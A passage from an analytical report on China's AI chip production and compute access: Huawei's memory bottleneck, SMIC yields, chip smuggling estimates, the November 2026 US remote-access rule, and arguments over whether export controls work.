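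CXMT is supposed to supply HBM as the stockpile runs out. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so much of the expansion in 2026 won't produce chips until 2027. This delay and the assumption that CXMT reaches each target only at the end of the year cut the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

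Even so, the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Popa reported that CXMT's HBM3E samples performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November 2026. Removing all 240,000 chips from the model would lower Huawei's total to about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3% of Nvidia's. The estimate for 2026 doesn't depend much on CXMT, but the estimates for later years do.

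Huawei also sells chips with HBM under its own brand, and Downing notes that it hasn't named the manufacturer. Huawei plans to present an HBM design with twice as many data connections in a given area as the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). More connections would let data move faster, but a manufacturer still has to make the stacks at a reasonable yield. Another Chinese maker, Fujian Jinhua (JHICC), produces only small quantities of HBM2E, the generation before HBM3, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026).

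Smuggled memory is the hardest source to measure. Epoch AI estimated it from the published revenue of two distributors that analysts suspect of smuggling, treating any unusual increase as illicit sales and converting the money to memory at $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information into one smuggling route. Packaging firms attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak to be useful in data centres. The US rules that apply to a package depend on its processor, so these packages can go to Hong Kong legally. Couriers then take them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory, often damaging it.

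A Shenzhen broker told The Information that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The investigation relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no volumes, but the price and Huawei's request that some customers find their own HBM both suggest a severe shortage.

The last source is slower memory of the kind found in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Huawei uses it, or something close to it, in the 950PR. That chip has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, and Huawei designed it for prefill, which needs less bandwidth than decode. This saves HBM, but every answer also needs decode, so a data centre using 950PRs would still need other chips better suited to decode. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer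 than a million chips in 2026. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's estimate would be 750,000.

### The gap on Chinese memory alone

With the stockpile gone, Huawei will depend on what Chinese companies can make and what smugglers can bring in. Epoch AI therefore also estimated Huawei's output with only Chinese HBM, leaving out the 950PR as well. The ratio between the two companies' output is then the product of two others:

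Nvidia's compute ÷ Huawei's compute = (Nvidia's usable HBM ÷ Huawei's usable HBM) × (Nvidia's compute per gigabyte ÷ Huawei's compute per gigabyte)

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The first factor covers the number of wafers that memory makers devote to HBM and the share of their output that works. It shrinks quickly as CXMT expands and improves its yield. The second factor grows because Nvidia's chips will become much faster without gaining memory at the same rate. Its Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI expects to be its main product in 2028, may perform about 38,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with 256 gigabytes of memory. Huawei would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

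Memory is therefore the main constraint in 2026, but by 2028 extra memory will help Huawei less. Even with as much usable HBM as Nvidia, it would produce only a ninth as much compute. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, only 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible, since the memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 a gigabyte. If the Shenzhen broker's $4,000 unit was a 24-gigabyte stack, the current price is closer to $170 a gigabyte, and the same quantity would cost more than $400 billion.

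The figures for 2028 are much less certain than those for 2026. Nvidia hasn't settled how much memory the Rubin Ultra will have, and reported configurations range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If each chip uses more memory, Nvidia can make fewer chips from the same memory supply, which would improve Huawei's relative position. Huawei could also put more logic beside each gigabyte, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC. The gap stays above 20 to 1 throughout Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for 2026 to 2028.

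A rougher and much more optimistic estimate for 2030 assumes that China will start 2 million memory wafers a month, well above some forecasts of 1.4 million, and devote 30% of them to HBM. That would be 18 times its HBM capacity at the end of 2026. The estimate also assumes that Huawei will make a chip with eight times the 4-bit speed of the Ascend 950, though it has published no specifications for one. On these assumptions, output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

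At that level, Huawei would produce about as much compute in a year as the whole world had installed by the end of 2025. But Nvidia's output will probably also grow between 2028 and 2030. Epoch AI expects it to quadruple between 2026 and 2028, and if it quadrupled again by 2030, Huawei's share would be about 3 to 4.5%.

### Smaller dies and SMIC's capacity

A more hopeful view of China starts with logic. If SMIC can already make far more dies than Huawei has memory for, output could jump as soon as the memory arrives. SMIC's capacity for Ascend chips depends on its yield, and the benefit of Huawei's smaller dies follows from the usual formula for random defects:

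yield = e^(−area × defect density)

Suppose SMIC has 0.2 defects per square centimetre. This is an illustrative figure, slightly better than the 0.26 implied by the phone-chip example in the previous section. The two die sizes then compare as follows:

- Ascend 910C, 665 square millimetres: e^(−6.65 × 0.2) ≈ 26%
- Ascend 950, 400 square millimetres: e^(−4.00 × 0.2) ≈ 45%

A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 106 of the larger dies or 177 of the smaller ones, ignoring losses at the edge. About 28 of the larger dies would work, or 79 of the smaller ones. Both chips use two dies, so one wafer would provide enough for 14 Ascend 910Cs or 39 Ascend 950s. The Ascend 950 has less logic than the 910C, but a wafer of its dies would still yield 1.7 times as much working silicon.

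The 950 is slower than the 910C, scoring about 0.5 H100e compared with about 0.8, so Huawei gets less compute from each package and each set of memory stacks. This tradeoff is questionable while memory is scarcer than silicon, but the 950 makes Huawei less dependent on dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million of those dies in violation of export controls, and they expected Huawei to run out by mid-2026.

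They also gave what they called a conservative estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. At the yield calculated above, that would provide enough dies for over 9 million Ascend 950s a year, six times as many chips as Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Huawei is also building its own factories and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024.

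McGuire is less confident in SMIC. Huawei's own roadmap showed the 950 as slower than the chip it replaced, which McGuire took as a sign that SMIC might be struggling and that TSMC might have made nearly all the 910C's dies. Another possible explanation is that smaller dies waste less silicon, as the yield calculation shows, so a manufacturer might prefer them even if it had plenty of wafers. It is uncertain how many Ascend dies SMIC can make, but the high price of memory and Huawei's request to customers suggest that HBM ran short before dies did.

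Plentiful memory would make Huawei a serious producer, but its output would still be far below Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM for every die, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, equal to about 4 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's output.

### Cambricon and the other chip designers

Huawei has several Chinese competitors. Cambricon's chips are popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Biren, MetaX, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips. Several designers trying different approaches are more likely to find a good one than Huawei alone. If Huawei moves production to its own factories, SMIC will have more capacity to make the other companies' chips.

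But they all need the same scarce memory. In September 2026 Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20 to 30% from two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). MetaX and another designer, Iluvatar CoreX, raised their prices by similar amounts. Cambricon's sales then fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened, Popa reported.

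Epoch AI assumes that this competition will reduce Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. If the other companies got as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei, they would add just under a third to the compute Huawei produces with Chinese HBM in 2026, and just under half in 2028. China's total in 2028 would then be around 1.5 million H100e, and Nvidia's would still be more than 60 times as large.

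### Linking thousands of chips

Huawei's most convincing way to make up for its weak chips is to connect more of them. Huawei (2025) says it shipped more than 300 of its 384-chip systems in 2025, to over 20 customers. Those systems contain about 115,000 chips, or a seventh of its output that year.

The successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins 8,192 chips. Its combined 4-bit speed is about 17 times that of a 72-chip rack of Nvidia's B300s, or 6.5 times that of a rack of the newer Rubin chips. It uses 114 times as many chips as one Nvidia rack, but a developer who wants one very large system may not mind.

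Huawei's 8,192-chip SuperPoD isn't equivalent to a giant Nvidia rack, because its chips can't all communicate equally well. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all of them do so at once. Huawei's 384-chip system can do this too, though with slower links. In the SuperPoD, 64 chips form a rack, 16 racks form a group, and eight groups form the whole system. Data travelling between distant chips has to cross shared links, which can become congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network but hasn't published how much data the network can carry from one half to the other, so outsiders can't tell how well the system works as a whole.

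The design suits mixture-of-experts models, which include many recent ones, better than other models. They contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips gives each chip less to store and compute. The chips exchange many messages, but most are tiny, so a link's bandwidth matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive each message. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could narrow the gap here with good software that keeps most of the traffic local, but has seen too little evidence from real workloads to assume that it does.

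Linking chips also can't make up for a shortage of them. Huawei has announced clusters of more than 500,000 and more than a million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects only enough 950DTs in 2026 to fill 39 SuperPoDs, which is fewer chips than the smaller cluster would need. McGuire calculated that, on very generous assumptions, Huawei could make about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its racks.

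### Memory bandwidth and the Ascend 960

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic speed in decode, when a model generates its output. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its total bandwidth would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% for arithmetic speed. The gap is therefore smaller for a developer who mainly wants to serve a finished model to many users, though it would still be about 30 to 1 in 2028.

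Huawei's chips also looked like good value until recently. At an assumed $20,000, the 950DT offered as much bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 Nvidia B300. But by September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a card with a 950DT, according to China Economic Review. At that price, the card offers about half as much bandwidth and a sixth as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the B300.

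Huawei announced in September 2026 that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would arrive nine months early, according to *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026). It should come out in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second, according to *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (ServerNews, 2026). That is 2.4 times the bandwidth of the 950DT and more than the 8 terabytes per second of Nvidia's B300, but Nvidia's Rubin reaches 22 terabytes per second.

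This announcement came after Epoch AI's model and makes one of its forecasts look too pessimistic about Huawei. The forecast, based on comparing Rubin with the 950, was that Nvidia's best chip would be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. If the 960 doubles the 950's arithmetic speed, as Huawei's roadmap projected, Nvidia's best chip will be about nine times as fast as Huawei's once the 960 ships.

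A better chip doesn't increase the supply of memory, though. Each 960DT uses as much memory as three of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs in the 2026 estimate. If it is only twice as fast, a fixed supply of HBM will provide about a third less compute in 960DTs than in those 950DTs. Stan reported that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The 960DT may be the best chip a Chinese company has designed, but it won't be evidence that China can produce such chips by itself.

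Huawei is also improving its networking. The new chips will go into a system with near-packaged optics, which Huawei calls an industry first (Li, 2026, *Huawei Connect 2026*). These optics convert electrical signals into light close to the processor, so the system uses less energy sending signals through copper. One version, the 960E, links more than 4,000 chips (Udinmwen, 2026, *Huawei’s newer systems can support models containing 10 trillion parameters*). Huawei had earlier planned a 15,488-chip system for the 960 generation.

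### LogicFolding after 2030

LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking two layers of logic, could help close the part of the gap that extra memory can't. It would let Huawei put more compute beside each gigabyte of memory without waiting for EUV machines. Some signals would also travel a short distance between layers instead of a long one across the die, which saves time and power. Huawei hopes to use 5 nm-class transistors to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

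Stacking might eventually help with memory too. Data now enters a logic die through its edges. Doubling the die's length and width quadruples its area and potential compute but only doubles its edge, which leaves less edge for memory connections per unit of compute. Placing memory directly above or below the logic would allow connections across the whole surface. Adding a second layer of logic without stacking memory this way would make the problem worse.

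The results from Huawei's first folded phone processor are promising, but the processor can't deliver both of its reported gains at once. Huawei reports a 41% reduction in power at what it calls equal performance, with the chip running at a lower voltage and clock speed than the previous one. It also reports a 13% higher top speed, but only at full voltage. Huawei folded only the processor's most critical parts.

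AI chips will be much harder to fold than phone chips. If 70% of small phone dies work, about half of all two-die stacks will have two good dies. With 800-square-millimetre dies from the same process, only about 1% will. Huawei can avoid much of this waste by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones, but it then has to align them individually, and a failed bond ruins both. Heat is also harder to remove from a stack, and an Ascend chip gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor.

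Timing is the bigger problem for a race this decade, because LogicFolding won't add any compute until the first folded Ascend arrives in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman should have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of its footprint, nearly four times as many as Huawei's AI chips will have until then. LogicFolding is a plausible reason to expect Huawei to do better in the 2030s, if it can produce large stacks at a good yield.

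### What cheap electricity can and can't do

China can supply data centres with power more easily than the United States can. This allows Chinese companies to use chips that American ones might reject for using too much power. It could also narrow the gap in working compute if American chips sit in storage while data centres wait for grid connections.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 81,000 H100e of older Ascend chips and equipment that draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which relies partly on satellite images of the cooling towers. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. A building due in early 2028 should add about 37,000 H100e of 950DTs and 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. The newer 950DT therefore seems to need more electricity for the same rated compute.

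China can easily power the AI chips it makes. At 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 3.2 gigawatts before cooling. China added 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Much of it was solar and wind, which produce well below their rated capacity on average, but the new supply still far exceeds what the chips would need. Even the optimistic estimate of 18 million H100e for 2030 would need only about 65 gigawatts at the same power per H100e, and chips will probably be more efficient by then.

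But Horinger has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, and more electricity wouldn't provide the chips it needs. A power shortage would cancel Nvidia's lead over Huawei in 2026 only if Nvidia's customers couldn't power about 24 of every 25 new chips.

Cheap power doesn't save much money either. Powering Horinger's equipment all year would cost about $90 million at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion to build and equip, so free electricity would save about 1.4% of that each year.

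## How much computing power does China have in all, despite export controls?

Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e of AI compute around the end of 2025, roughly an eighth of the world's total, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Chinese-designed chips provided only about a third of Chinese companies' compute.

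| Source of compute | H100e | 90% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, independently reached nearly the same total by estimating how much compute China would need to train and run its models. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk's range for the total is still wide, from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e.

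### Why estimates of China's share run from 5% to 15%

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest estimate, with Chinese companies owning just over 5% at the end of 2025. Five American companies owned over 70%, and Google alone had about 25%. Epoch AI divided chip sales among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and capital spending. The 5% excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

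Adding back smuggled and rented compute explains most of the difference from ChinaTalk's figure. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about 3% of the world total, and ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute is about 5%. With the chips that Chinese companies own openly, China's share comes to about 13%.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 10% and the United States' at 72%. These figures show where AI chips have ended up since 2022, based on customs records and China's domestic production. They probably include some smuggled chips, since a shipment that breaks American law can still pass openly through Chinese customs. Rented chips count towards the country where they are located.

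The highest estimate, 15%, is also the oldest. Epoch AI estimated that China had this share of the computing power in the world's known AI clusters in May 2025. Many clusters are undisclosed, so the figure depends on which companies disclose theirs. China's share of ownership has also fallen over time, so an older estimate should be higher.

ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China amount to 1.8 million H100e, and a Chinese official figure offers a rough check. One of ChinaTalk's readers pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second). If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate. If it refers to 8-bit, it equals about 800,000.

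China's share has probably fallen again in 2026. Nvidia alone will make about 23 million H100e this year, and China would need an eighth of that, or 2.9 million, to keep its share. Chinese designers will produce around 1.1 million. At least another 1.8 million would have to come from imports, smuggling and new rentals, and more once Google's and Amazon's chips are included.

### From the A100 to the H200

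The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. Its rule applied to chips that had both high arithmetic speed and fast connections to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded by selling versions in China, the A800 and H800, that had slower connections but almost the same arithmetic speed.

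BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023, with much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates China's legal purchases as follows:

| Chip | Legal sales ended | Number bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
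| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Varied | 36,000 | 22,000 |

Chinese customers bought almost 13 times as many H20s as H800s but got only about twice as much rated compute. The 2023 revision of the export controls therefore made a large difference for training, but it did much less to limit inference, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than an H100 for serving a finished model, so the figure of 224,000 H100e greatly understates what the H20s can do for Chinese AI services.

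In December 2024 the US government extended the controls to HBM, which led to the memory shortage that now limits Huawei. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

Washington required a licence to export the H20 to China in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then limited imports of the chip. In December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by having officials review applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

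Beijing again restricted purchases by Chinese companies. It took several months to let them order H200s, and then allowed orders only for specific institutions and applications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. The Chinese government wants its AI companies to compete internationally, which takes good chips, but it also wants them to buy from Chinese chipmakers. An H200 counts as about one H100e. A million of them would add more compute than all the Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026, so Beijing's limits on purchases could matter as much as Washington's export controls.

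### Smuggled chips

In a typical large smuggling scheme, a company in Southeast Asia orders servers as if for its own use and sends them on to China. Chinese law doesn't prohibit selling them, so dealers there can advertise. In August 2024 the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips.

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It concludes with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Epoch AI estimated the total both from the chips that left legitimate supply chains and from the chips on sale in China.

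The supply-chain calculation starts with indictments and news investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted. Half of that comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. Another 111,000 H100e of the alleged total come from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

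Epoch AI then has to guess how much smuggling nobody has noticed. Its central assumption is that journalists and investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, which would imply 1.1 million H100e if every allegation were true. Its median estimate is lower, at about 530,000, because some allegations are probably false and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

Epoch AI estimates the market inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. It assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds chips that buyers obtain without a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. The two results support each other less than they seem to, because both have very wide ranges and rely on some of the same cases.

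New evidence can change these estimates considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

Researchers can look for smuggling in trade statistics without relying on anonymous dealers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy around 180,000 H100e at the price in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 each.

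The mismatch is larger in trade with Taiwan. *No Red Flags*, written for SemiAnalysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), found that China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it goes first, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Ordinary servers, which are legal, can take the same route, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove smuggling. The prices are better evidence, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server.

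Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this suspicious trade in 2026. At the Supermicro price, that would buy about 600,000 H100e, almost as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for the previous two years combined. They think even more chips reach China through re-exports from the United States.

SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China account for more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. An H100 draws about 700 watts and a newer B200 about 1,000, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. If the estimate refers to whole data centres, 1.5 gigawatts would be enough for 1.1 million H100s, or for 750,000 B200s, which have as much computing power as 1.9 million H100s. Both H100 totals are well above Epoch AI's median, partly because they include 2026. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data to subscribers and has published only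 some of it, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now accepts that some smuggling took place. Two House committees questioned him in private for 11 hours on 1 December 2026. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the senior Democrat Gregory Meeks, who said Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China, after earlier denials. Huang said Nvidia had obeyed the law and, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips. Nvidia says it voluntarily stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, although the government had neither blacklisted the company nor formally warned Nvidia about it.

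The testimony did little to establish how many chips China got. Huang could not say how many Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that the committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". The Information's *Everything That Led to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Return* reports that Huang had resigned on 12 November over a relationship with a woman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later. The woman was a former Megaspeed executive. The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December, and its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Megaspeed.

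### Dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Chinese companies have also evaded the controls by obtaining chip components rather than finished chips. Huawei is barred from using TSMC's factories, but an intermediary can order logic dies under its own name and pass them on to Huawei. SemiAnalysis found in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies this way.

Huawei's acquisition of 2.9 million TSMC dies may be the largest evasion of export controls, but most estimates count the finished chips as Chinese, which obscures it. At two dies each, that would be enough for 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs, or about 1.1 million H100e. This is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled Nvidia chips, though Huawei lacked the memory to finish so many and some dies were probably faulty. ChinaTalk includes 600,000 single-die Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 two-die 910Cs in China's domestic total. Those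 chips contain 1.9 million dies, so TSMC could in principle have made all of them.

The US government has made this route much harder. A January 2025 rule requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless a trusted designer or packaging company shows otherwise. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer and its parent company are based.

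### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use chips that it wasn't allowed to import, as long as they stayed outside China. For example, it could rent them from a cloud provider in Malaysia and use them over the internet from Beijing.

ChinaTalk estimated the amount by listing known projects, assigning each a range of possible sizes and combining them in a simulation. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered deals. This is the weakest step, because there is little evidence for any particular multiplier. American cloud providers would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese companies.

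Rented chips are often better than those in China because they include Nvidia's newest models. The distance to a foreign data centre is unlikely to be a serious obstacle to large training runs, because the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the developer only has to send the training data and collect the finished model. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are useful for such runs, since signals take longer to travel between China and a data centre abroad. A reader raised an objection similar to the one above and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were the bigger problem.

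Rented compute makes up 36% of the compute available to Chinese companies, according to ChinaTalk's figures. Its main weakness is that another government can cut off access.

### The rule on remote access

To limit these rentals, the US government introduced a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm guide, explains that companies now need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies or their subsidiaries. The same requirement applies if the data centre's customers are companies from Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

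Compute is significant above a total processing performance of 12,000,000. In H100s, that works out as follows:

- One H100: 1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 bits ≈ 15,800
- Threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

With B200s, which are about 2.5 times as fast, the limit is around 300 chips, or just over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. This limit is far too low for a frontier training run, which takes tens of thousands of chips, but it allows smaller experiments and modest online services.

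BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, so a customer can't get around the limit by renting 700 H100s in each of many buildings and connecting them. Unconnected sites may still work for inference, since each can answer users without the others. The rule also covers changes of use, so an operator can't import chips for a local customer and later give a Chinese customer access above the limit.

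The rule also targets smuggling. Most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for American companies and their subsidiaries. Shipments already on their way have until 21 December to arrive. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may lose access to future chips.

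In immediate response to the rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and some banks have put related data-centre loans on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. The firm expects that Chinese developers may move training to China and keep inference abroad.

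It isn't clear how strictly officials will apply the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called their role unprecedented in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The government can also change the rule, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. According to Nanos and colleagues, one gap remains because Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the controls on remote use a firmer legal basis.

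### Do the controls work or backfire?

Supporters argue that the controls deny China compute during the years when it matters most. They include Scott and the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, who told Huang at the hearing that he had put profit ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). McGuire, who calculated Huawei's production deficit, also wants to keep the controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for strong controls in a January 2025 essay. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and could gain customers if they have fewer chips.

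Many supporters of the export controls accept that some restricted chips still reach China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to significantly undermine the controls. It recommends better enforcement, including a requirement to notify the government about AI chip exports.

The controls still have some effect despite the leaks, because smuggled chips are expensive. Epoch AI found that dealers may charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and buyers can't count on Nvidia for repairs. It also thinks smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the computing power of the American cloud companies.

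Nvidia is the most prominent critic of the controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had strengthened Chinese competitors. He wants Chinese developers to build on American chips and software, which would make it harder for them to switch. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. In late 2023 it reported that China and a few smaller restricted markets had been providing 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue, and it took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 chips and related orders after the US restricted H20 exports in April 2025.

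Chinese chipmakers have gained market share. As Blablová and Rahman noted, Nvidia had 90% of China's AI compute before the controls. In 2025, Chinese companies took nearly 41% of the country's market for AI accelerator servers, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes As Domestic Chipmakers Enjoy Bigger Share* (2026), which cites the research firm IDC. They delivered about 1.65 million AI chips. Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers benefit whenever the US or Chinese government keeps Nvidia out.

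But Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute largely because Nvidia had stopped selling there, so Huawei's larger share doesn't necessarily mean that China has more compute. The demand for smuggled Nvidia chips suggests that many of Huawei's customers preferred them.

It is also unclear how much of the shift to Chinese chips Washington could reverse. When the US government allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again, and later the H200, Beijing stepped in both times to limit purchases, which suggests that American controls were not the only cause of the shift. Critics can plausibly reply that Beijing learned from the earlier controls not to depend on American suppliers, and that lifting them later couldn't restore its trust. But that is mainly an argument against having started the controls, and it doesn't show that selling more chips now would slow Huawei down.

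The argument about lost revenue is stronger for some chips than for others. Nvidia made the H20 only for the Chinese market, so it had few other buyers for the chips it had in stock. But when memory and packaging are scarce, Nvidia can usually sell new Blackwell chips elsewhere if it can't sell them in China. The November rule also hurts cloud companies in Southeast Asia that invested in data centres for Chinese customers when this was legal.

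### What China might have built without controls

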